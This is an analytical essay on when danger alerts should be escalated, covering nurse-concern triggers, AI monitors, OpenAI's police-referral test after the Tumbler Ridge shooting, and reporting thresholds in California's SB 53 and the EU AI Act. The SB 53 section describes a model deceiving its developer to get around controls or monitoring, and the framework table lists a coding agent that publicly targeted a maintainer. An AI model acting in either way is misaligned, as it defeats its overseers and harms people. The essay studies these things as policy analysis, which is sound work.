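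Even accurate alerts may achieve nothing. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises a 2013 trial in which software monitored 19,116 patients at one American hospital and flagged those at high risk. The alerts were highly specific, meaning that they seldom flagged patients who were not heading for intensive care or death. But sending them to the nurse manager in real time did not change how many patients died or went to intensive care. Staff may have ignored the alerts, or they may have responded but already known that the patient was in trouble.

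Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 other trials and found no clear reduction in deaths from fixed rules, predictive models or continuous monitoring, though most of the evidence was too weak to rule out a benefit. They left CONCERN out of the main comparison because it covered intensive care as well as ordinary wards. CONCERN's success is therefore unusual, and other hospitals would need to repeat it before anyone could say that unexplained concern generally makes a better alert.

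### Which of these conditions an AI monitor has

A nurse's worry works as a trigger partly because the team can check it quickly. In the study of 3,841 patients, the team typically arrived three minutes after the call. Its members could examine the patient, repeat the measurements and leave if nothing was wrong. Even a small chance of danger justifies a check this quick, but surgery would require more evidence than a nurse's unease.

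A reviewer can check an AI monitor's alert almost as easily as hospital staff can check a nurse's concern, because the transcript is available at once. But the reviewer may learn less. A blood test can settle whether a patient has an infection, while a disturbing conversation may leave the reviewer unsure whether the user was serious. The hospital evidence supports letting a monitor send an unexplained alert to a reviewer, but it doesn't support sending one straight to the police.

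The monitor's experience is harder to compare with a nurse's. A language model has learned from far more text than a nurse could read, but it often judges a person from one session. A nurse may watch the same patient for a whole shift and can take another reading when something seems off. Similarly, a developer could let the monitor request the account's history. These requests might be informative, as nurses' extra checks are for CONCERN. The developer could test whether sessions that prompt many requests are more dangerous.

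The monitor's biggest disadvantage is probably that it gets less feedback than a nurse. A nurse usually finds out within a day or two whether a patient got worse, and can learn which worries to trust. A user who sets off a monitor may log off, and the developer may never find out what happened. Developers can get quicker feedback on an agent because they can inspect the files it changed. They could also plant test cases with known answers, but these only teach a monitor about dangers that somebody has already thought of.

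Hospitals don't always get clear feedback either. If a patient moves to intensive care and recovers, the move may have been life-saving or unnecessary. Rossetti's team dealt with this in the CONCERN trial by randomly assigning units and comparing deaths between the groups. A developer could send unexplained flags to reviewers for a random half of its accounts and compare the harm later found in each half. But almost 1% of the patients receiving usual care in that trial died. If only one AI session in 100,000 is dangerous, the developer's trial would have to be enormous to detect a difference.

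With danger that rare, a far larger share of the monitor's alerts would also be false alarms, even if it judged as well as a nurse. Nurses have only a few patients each and have to face the team after a needless call, which limits how often they call. A monitor has neither limit and could over-report as banks do.

A worried nurse and the response team also both understand that the patient may be dying, and the team knows how to look for the common causes. An AI monitor's alert could concern fraud, violence, a stolen password or just an odd style of writing, and each needs a different check. The monitor could use something like the Dutch checklist to list the features of the session that seemed wrong for a reviewer, even if it could not predict what they would lead to.

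## OpenAI's test for telling the police, before and after Tumbler Ridge

A hospital team can examine a patient within minutes of a nurse's call and leave if nothing is wrong. A company that reports a user to the police can't easily stop what follows, so it has more reason to want specifics first. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff banned the account of a ChatGPT user called Jesse Van Rootselaar but decided not to call the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself.

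OpenAI's test for calling the police was close to a rule that reviewers must name a concrete predicted harm, applied at the last step of review. The company has since relaxed the test and says it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police.

### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, on 26 February 2026. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then assessed whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to tell the police. They closed the account for a policy violation but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a police referral.

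Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that the user had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police. Summaries of the newspaper's report differ on who decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management, while Fortune (2026) attributes it to the employees.

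People suing OpenAI allege that the company's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The newer complaints also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. His published remarks don't settle whether the investigators recommended a call.

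That dispute matters for judging the test. If reviewers applied it in good faith and found too little detail, the test is why OpenAI didn't tell the police. If they thought the threat was credible and managers overruled them, a looser test might have made no difference, because managers could still have overruled them.

On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Republic reported that OpenAI employees contacted the RCMP after learning of the shooting. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not having alerted the police.

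### How the test changed

The closest published version of the old test is in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which came out two months after the ban. The later version is in the policy of 28 April 2026, which also describes OpenAI's review process.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger required | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
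| What OpenAI does | May refer the case to the police | Notifies the police |
| Detail the user must give | Not stated | Need not discuss "the target, means, and timing" |
| Who judges hard cases | A small team trained on OpenAI's policies | Staff, with help from mental health and behavioural experts |

In February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's criteria now allowed for a user who "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of violence but might still be about to commit it. Under the new criteria, OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if it found the account today.

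Target, means and timing are three of the five parts of a full prediction. The new wording suggests that at least one of them was missing from the conversations in June 2025, though OpenAI has not said which. The company's descriptions of what its reviewers found also vary slightly. O'Leary's phrase was that they had not found "credible and imminent planning", which could mean they found a credible plan with no date. The Republic reported the company as saying they found no "credible or imminent planning", which would mean they found neither.

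The new test is still a kind of named-harm rule, because reviewers have to predict violence against other people. They can now infer it from the whole conversation, even if the user doesn't supply the details. A reviewer who finds a user disturbing but can't say why would still have no grounds to call the police.

OpenAI also kept the word "imminent", which is hard to reconcile with this case because the attack came nearly eight months after the ban. Perhaps reviewers would now treat some feature of the conversations as a sign of imminent violence, and would have correctly identified the danger while expecting the attack too soon. Or OpenAI may give the word less weight than it appears to carry. O'Leary didn't explain which feature of the account would now qualify it for referral to the police, so an outsider can't use the example to predict how OpenAI would treat another user.

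Her assurance is also difficult to test. She gave it 16 days after the attack, when the company knew what the user had done. A better test would mix the June 2025 conversations with those of hundreds of other banned users, remove the names, and ask reviewers who had never seen the conversations which accounts they would refer to the police under the new criteria. That would show how many harmless users would be referred along with the dangerous one.

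Part of the change may have come before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago". She didn't mention re-examining accounts that reviewers had already banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its threshold could run its old cases through the new test, much as investigators search old bank reports when a new name comes up. But it would need to have kept the records, which reduces users' privacy.

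### What the police already knew

Officers had visited the Van Rootselaar home several times over several years because of concerns about her mental health. They had also taken her to be assessed under the province's Mental Health Act, an RCMP deputy commissioner said, according to CTV News. Global News (2026) reported that police had seized guns from the home a couple of years earlier and returned them after a successful court petition. DW reported that she had once held a gun licence, though no guns were registered in her name.

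As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's reviewers knew none of this history when they read the conversations, and the police, who did know it, hadn't seen the conversations. A teenager who describes shootings to a chatbot could be writing a story, but she is more worrying if police have previously removed guns from the house and taken her to hospital for assessment.

The old test was therefore partly circular. OpenAI needed evidence that a threat was credible before it would contact the police, but some of the best evidence was in police files, and the company could learn of it only by contacting them. Requiring detail before escalation works when the person escalating can get that detail alone, but if the recipient has it, the requirement can stop that person from asking for it.

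An invented example shows how much a records check can add. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts for violent content, and five of the users are planning an attack. Police have had earlier contact with the households of three of those five and of about 50 (5%) of the other 995.

| | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Chance that a user is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banned users | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
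| Household known to police | 3 | about 50 | about 5.7% |
| Household not known to police | 2 | about 945 | about 0.2% |

The check singles out the 53 users in the middle row, who are about 11 times as dangerous as the average banned user. In the earlier cost test, a full police response was justified once the probability reached 5%, so officers should look into these 53 people and leave the rest alone. But OpenAI can't identify them, and it would refer nobody if it applied the 5% threshold to its own evidence.

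Without limits, this argument would justify sending the police almost everything, because any user might match a record somewhere. It is strongest when a match is fairly likely and the check is quick and discreet. In the example, police would receive 947 names for which they had no record, including two of the five attackers. Earlier police contact is also an unfair guide to danger. Families call the police about mental illness far more often than about murder, so a system that relied on those records would cast suspicion on people who had once needed help.

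As a compromise, a company could ask the police for a records check without asking for a visit, and the police could delete the name if they found nothing. O'Leary promised the Canadian government direct points of contact with its police. These might make such checks easier, but she said they were for cases that already qualified for referral.

OpenAI could also have learned more by continuing to watch the account. Banning it was a reasonable response to misuse, but that ended the monitoring, and any later signs would appear in an account that the company had not connected with the first one. A monitor that can't keep watching a person after it acts has more reason to tell someone else beforehand.

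### Whether a call would have prevented the attack

British Columbia argues in its own lawsuit against OpenAI that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The word "could" is fair, but a stronger claim would be hard to support.

The police had already visited, arranged assessments and taken guns away, but the guns had been returned. According to Global News, officers had never seized the two firearms they believe she used in the attack. A visit in June 2025 might have missed those weapons, and she might have told officers that the conversations were fiction.

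On the other hand, the conversations would have been new evidence for a doctor deciding whether to keep her in hospital, or for a court deciding whether guns should stay in the house. The RCMP said its last contact with her was "sometime last year", but did not say whether this was before or after the ban. Any officers who visited in the second half of 2025 would not have known what OpenAI knew.

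If a referral's possible benefit is weighed against the police time it takes, even a modest chance of preventing eight deaths would justify a good deal of that time. But OpenAI had to decide whether to make a referral without knowing that this user was the dangerous one, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts it banned that month.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and said these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a particular victim or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers can't tell whether the relaxed criteria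 increased referrals.

The same total could come from a very good system or a very bad one. All the figures in this table except the 200 are invented.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Real dangers among them | 150 | 10 | 150 |
| Real dangers not referred | 10 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Share of referrals that are true | 75% | 5% | 75% |
| Recall | 94% | 50% | 9% |

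Publishing the number of arrests would help distinguish System B from the others, although an arrest doesn't prove that someone was dangerous. Distinguishing A from C is much harder because it requires counting the dangers OpenAI missed. The company could start by checking, after each known attack, whether the attacker had used ChatGPT and what OpenAI's monitors had done.

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred at most about one in a million of them to the police during the quarter. In the first half of 2026, it also sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the American clearing house for such cases, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals. The law requires companies to report child abuse material, and software can often recognise a known image, whereas a referral about violence depends on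 a judgement of what someone will do. The low number of police referrals suggests that OpenAI's threshold is still high, but it could also mean that few users give any sign of planning violence.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, is due in early 2027. OpenAI has promised data on how well its safeguards work but has not committed to publishing data on false alarms or outcomes.

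### An arrest in Brazil

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupting plots with links to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. According to Rijo, the authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

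The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a court released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

The referral may have saved a child's life if the plan was real, but if it wasn't, a man lost nearly two months of freedom over something he typed. The chatbot's missing replies could help settle this, since they might show whether he was writing fiction or whether the chatbot had encouraged him. A company that reports a conversation should send enough of both sides for the police to judge it. Otherwise the police can't check the prediction, much as the officers in Baltimore County didn't hear of the principal's doubt about the gun.

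The case is also poor evidence about the relaxed criteria. The farmer had allegedly named his victims and what he meant to do to them, so even a fairly strict named-harm rule would have allowed the referral. If he spent 54 days in custody before 13 August, police arrested him around 20 June. OpenAI must have contacted the FBI before then, so this referral is not one of the 200 it made between July and September.

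### The privacy case for a high threshold

In her letter, O'Leary cited users' privacy as one reason it is difficult to decide whether to call the police. The privacy argument for a high threshold is that nearly all the people who write about violence to a chatbot are harmless. They are writing crime novels, asking about the news, describing violent thoughts that frighten them, or saying things in anger that they would never act on. If OpenAI had reported all 1,000 banned users in the earlier example, it would have given the police the private conversations of 995 people who were planning nothing.

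A referral can harm such people even if the police soon lose interest. Armed officers may come to the door of someone in a mental health crisis. The person's name may stay in a police file and count against them years later. In some countries, the police might use the conversation to pursue a political opponent. A company that reads messages and passes on what it finds can also give the police material they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

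The other main objection is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. Someone who tells a chatbot they are thinking about violence might be persuaded to see a doctor. If they fear the police, they may say nothing or use an AI model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument in August 2025, when it said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

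Supporters of a lower threshold can reply that much of the intrusion happens before a referral is possible. In the Tumbler Ridge case, software had scanned the conversations, employees had read and discussed them, and OpenAI had closed the account. Keeping the matter inside the company spared the user only the involvement of the police. The people with the power to escalate also had a commercial interest in how the decision would look. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that only the people who profit from these safety systems examine them.

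That reply is persuasive for a small group of accounts that trained staff have read and found alarming. It is a much weaker reason for sending automated flags straight to the police, because most of those flags would concern people whose conversations no human had read.

OpenAI can also alert people other than the police. According to Constantin, since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Like the police, a parent may be able to supply the missing detail, such as whether there is a gun in the house or whether the teenager is writing a film script. Alerting a parent also carries less risk of an armed response. Some parents will ignore the alert, though, and others may be violent themselves or in danger from the teenager.

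### The duty to protect an identifiable victim

American courts faced a similar conflict over therapists 50 years ago. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

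Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The duty applies even if the therapist doesn't know when or how the patient would attack.

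The same court limited the duty four years later in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood without saying which one. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day of his release. The court held that the county had no duty to warn local families, partly because so many general warnings would do little to make anyone safer. This false-alarm argument for a named-harm rule also appears in complaints about the colour-coded terror alerts.

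Requiring an identifiable victim makes most sense when the warning is meant for the victim, because no one can warn a person they can't identify. The requirement makes less sense for warnings to the police, who can act on the suspect's identity. OpenAI knew which account it was worried about, even if it didn't know whom the user might attack.

Canada's Supreme Court took a slightly broader view of who can be a victim in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case from British Columbia. A psychiatrist working for the defence wanted to disclose that an accused man planned to kill prostitutes in part of Vancouver. The court allowed the disclosure and said judges should ask whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger is imminent. Students at a particular school could be such a group. The ruling permitted the psychiatrist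 to speak but did not create a general duty to do so.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory warnings backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted different versions of the *Tarasoff* rule and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped talking about violence, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Other changes in those states could explain some of the difference, and the result may not apply to chatbots, which can't treat a patient for months as a therapist can. The study is still a reason to take seriously the concern that people will stop confiding.

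### Where the lawsuits stand

It is unclear whether *Tarasoff* applies to an AI company. The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI does not examine or treat its users. But the company reviews some conversations for signs of violence and has set its own standard for calling the police, so the plaintiffs can argue that it took on a responsibility to do this carefully. In a separate case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

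Victims and their families filed seven Tumbler Ridge cases in April 2026. Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more on 2 September. They accuse OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, Claims Journal (2026) reported. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later in September, the province announced that it had filed its own suit.

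OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss dozens of the claims. It argues that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that they raise questions about local policing, mental health care and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If OpenAI succeeds, a Canadian court may have to decide whether to recognise a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI should have called the police.

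Outsiders may soon be able to judge some of the evidence. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the conversations to be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI wanted to keep them sealed, citing privacy law, but Corley found its reasons too vague and noted that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. Her ruling concerns court records about a user who has died, and does not decide how much a company may tell the police about a living user.

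## Legal thresholds for reporting AI dangers

OpenAI wrote its own test for calling the police, but lawmakers have begun to decide when companies must report dangers from AI. Laws in California and the European Union mostly require a report only after someone has been harmed. California also protects some employees who warn of a danger earlier, if they can describe it fairly precisely.

An invented case helps to compare the thresholds. An engineer on an AI developer's safety team runs the same tests on each week's version of a new model. Over six weeks, the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses falls from 98% to 91%, and nobody can explain why. The engineer thinks something is going wrong but can't say who will be hurt, how or when.

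### What California companies must report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to meet that threshold as of January.

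These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
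- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

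Only the deception category covers incidents before anyone is harmed. It works like an intelligence indicator, because the developer must report an observable sign of danger without knowing what the model would have done next. The developer must still connect the deception to a kind of catastrophe the law lists.

The high threshold has already excluded real events. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can fall outside all four categories. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules after alarm about rogue AI, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state announced its next steps in November, but a governor's order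 can't change the law's definition of an incident.

Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Nobody can yet measure the false alarms, and the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027.

### When California protects an employee

SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who warn of a danger before it causes harm. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. They can warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

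This threshold is close to a named-harm rule. The employee has to identify a kind of disaster and its approximate size, though not a victim or a date. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and that hundreds of deaths might not either if they happened separately. An engineer would also struggle to calculate such figures for a new technology, so some may not report dangers that do qualify.

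The company has no matching duty to report such a danger as an incident, so an engineer could have legal protection for warning the attorney general about something the company need not report. This gap is partly filled by a requirement that developers with annual revenue above $500 million regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, usually every three months.

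These large developers must also give the same employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it needs only a good-faith belief in the danger, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The lower standard is appropriate because an internal review takes little effort. But LawAI notes that if the company identifies and punishes someone who reported in good faith, that person is protected against retaliation only if they had reasonable cause.

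### How judges treat remote or ill-defined dangers

The phrase in SB 53 closely resembles one in federal law, which since 1978 has protected federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That wording is still in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302*. California judges don't have to follow federal rulings on the phrase, but they may well consult them.

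In the leading case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post and a congressional aide in 2003 that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe. The government suspended her within days of the newspaper's article and dismissed her the following July.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that judges assessing a warning of danger should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. The court quoted an earlier ruling that the law does not protect someone who reveals a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril". It also quoted a 1978 Senate report, under which a nuclear engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would be protected, but an employee who complains that the Environmental Protection Agency is not doing enough for the environment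 would not.

The engineer in the Senate's example has identified a fault but no victim or date, so a fairly incomplete prediction can meet the standard. Under the timing factor, a warning about a harm ten years away gets less protection than a warning about one expected next week, although the earlier warning leaves more time to prevent the harm.

The board that hears federal employment disputes then sorted Chambers's statements one by one in Merit Systems Protection Board's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011). These are some of its decisions, including one that the appeals court had already made:

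| What Chambers said | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers instead of four | Yes | The harm had happened, and she gave its cause |
| Officers were ignoring drunk drivers because an arrest would take two of them off the road | Yes | The danger to other drivers already existed |
| Officers were working 12-hour shifts with few breaks | No | She gave no example of a resulting danger |
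| The shortage would "almost surely" lead to a death or the loss of a national monument | No | She gave no facts by which to judge the prediction |

The board called the last statement too speculative, even though it named the most dramatic harm. The complaint about shifts was factual but lacked a stated consequence. Chambers needed both a fact and a danger that followed from it. A monitor that followed only the named-harm rule could predict a death without citing any facts, which would meet only half of this standard.

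The standard was also hard to apply. An administrative judge found that none of her statements qualified. In 2009 the board's two members disagreed about whether any did, according to the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). The court ruled in that case that her statement about traffic accidents qualified. In 2011, more than seven years after she spoke, the board found that others did too and cancelled her dismissal. If judges need that long to agree, an employee can hardly be sure beforehand that a warning is specific enough.

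### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
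- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The provider has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Suppose hospital software ranks a patient as low priority and the patient dies while waiting. The provider must report the death if the ranking is reasonably likely to have contributed to it, even though the software did not kill the patient directly and a doctor might have made the same choice.

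A company can be unsure about the cause and still have to report, but it can't report under this article if the harm is only a prediction. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call the item on fundamental rights a partial exception, because a company can breach a right without injuring anyone. They doubt that developers could apply it, since someone would first have to list all the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in the company's data.

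Another provision, Article 20, covers some harm that has not happened yet. A provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authorities. But the EU appears to have postponed this duty. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027. Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, but companies may have little to report under it until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

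Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The voluntary code of practice for these developers goes a little further than the Act's definition, since signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days.

### Articulable facts and police stops

American police may briefly stop someone on evidence that would not justify an arrest. In 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, watched two men take turns walking past a shop, looking in the window and conferring. They made about a dozen trips. McFadden suspected they were planning an armed robbery, so he stopped them, patted them down and found guns on both.

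In upholding the search in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that, with reasonable inferences, justify the stop. A hunch is not enough, but the officer doesn't have to prove a crime or know all its details. McFadden, the officer in the case, had a likely crime in mind but could not have said when it would happen. The court also found that the men's actions, though each might have been innocent alone, together justified a closer look. That makes the test better suited to diffuse harm than a law triggered only by a single incident.

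The low threshold permits only a limited response. An officer with articulable facts can question a person and, if there is reason to think the person is armed, pat down their clothes. An arrest requires stronger evidence, which is consistent with the cost test.

However, requiring facts doesn't prevent false alarms. New York City's police made 4.4 million of these stops between January 2004 and June 2012. According to the federal court's ruling in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), 88% led to no arrest or summons, and officers found a weapon in only 1.5% of their weapon searches. Officers recorded their reasons on a form with boxes for vague signs such as "furtive movements". Between 2004 and 2009, the share of stops for which they named no specific suspected crime rose from 1% to 36%. The court found the city's practices unconstitutional and racially discriminatory.

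The figures show that stated facts are a weak safeguard if nobody can check them. A reviewer can't verify a furtive movement afterward, but can look up a line that an AI monitor quotes from a transcript. The figures don't show whether making officers name a crime would have helped, because an officer can write "robbery" as easily as tick a box.

### A proposal for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It sorts incidents into "escalate", for those that need countries to coordinate, "alert", for those that call for sharing information or support, and "discard". An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

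1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
5. Has there been a recognised type of harm, and was it severe or catastrophic (Level 4 or 5 on the framework's scale)?
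6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident goes no further if it fails the first test or the second excludes it. If it meets the third, it is escalated immediately, even if nobody has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. They argue that waiting for confirmed harm makes little sense because a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what the person did next.

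They tried the framework on ten documented incidents:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; mass sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
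| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later attacked a school |

The ricin case failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, so it never reached the third, which treats help with such weapons as urgent. The school attack, apparently the one in Tumbler Ridge, did not qualify because AI had not caused it. Requiring AI to have caused the harm is reasonable for a framework about harm from AI, but it leaves out cases where an AI monitor detects a danger and the company doesn't pass on the warning.

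Grouping incidents was the framework's main advantage over SB 53 and the AI Act. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate only Level 2 or 3, but the assessors escalated the whole group. They say, slightly inconsistently, that the group was severe enough to escalate but that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached Level 4 in any one category. The scale had no way to combine moderate harms of different kinds, so the result seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement.

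The team also varied details of each incident, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to find what would change the result. But they designed the framework and judged the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. They did not test any ordinary, harmless events, so the exercise gives no false alarm rate.

Ongoing harm is also difficult to handle. If chatbots are always harming some users in many countries, the criteria for spread are always met, so the framework can only produce a permanent alarm or none. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate of harm and escalating when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to count and collect enough data to establish the normal rate.

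### The engineer's unexplained results

The engineer with the falling refusal rate would get little help from most of these tests:

| Test | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, warning the attorney general | Probably no protection | The drop doesn't yet point to a catastrophe of the listed kinds |
| SB 53, company's duty | No incident report | Nobody has come to harm, and the model has not deceived anyone |
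| Federal whistleblower law, if the engineer worked for the government | Probably no protection | There are facts but no stated consequence, as with the long police shifts |
| EU serious-incident rules | No report | There is no harm for the model to have caused |
| *Terry*, by analogy | Enough for a brief check | The figures are specific, and weakening safeguards are a reasonable inference |
| International framework | Discard | There has been neither harm nor a near miss |

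The engineer might still find a consequence by looking more closely at the results. If most of the newly answered requests were for expert help with biological weapons, the engineer could describe a danger that SB 53 recognises. But the engineer would need time and access to the data, and a manager might refuse these because the engineer has no specific danger to report.

SB 53 also allows some reports that don't predict harm. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if the company's framework says it will investigate any unexplained fall in refusals and it has not done so, the engineer can report that failure. LawAI says that all employees, not only those on safety teams, are protected when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by the company.

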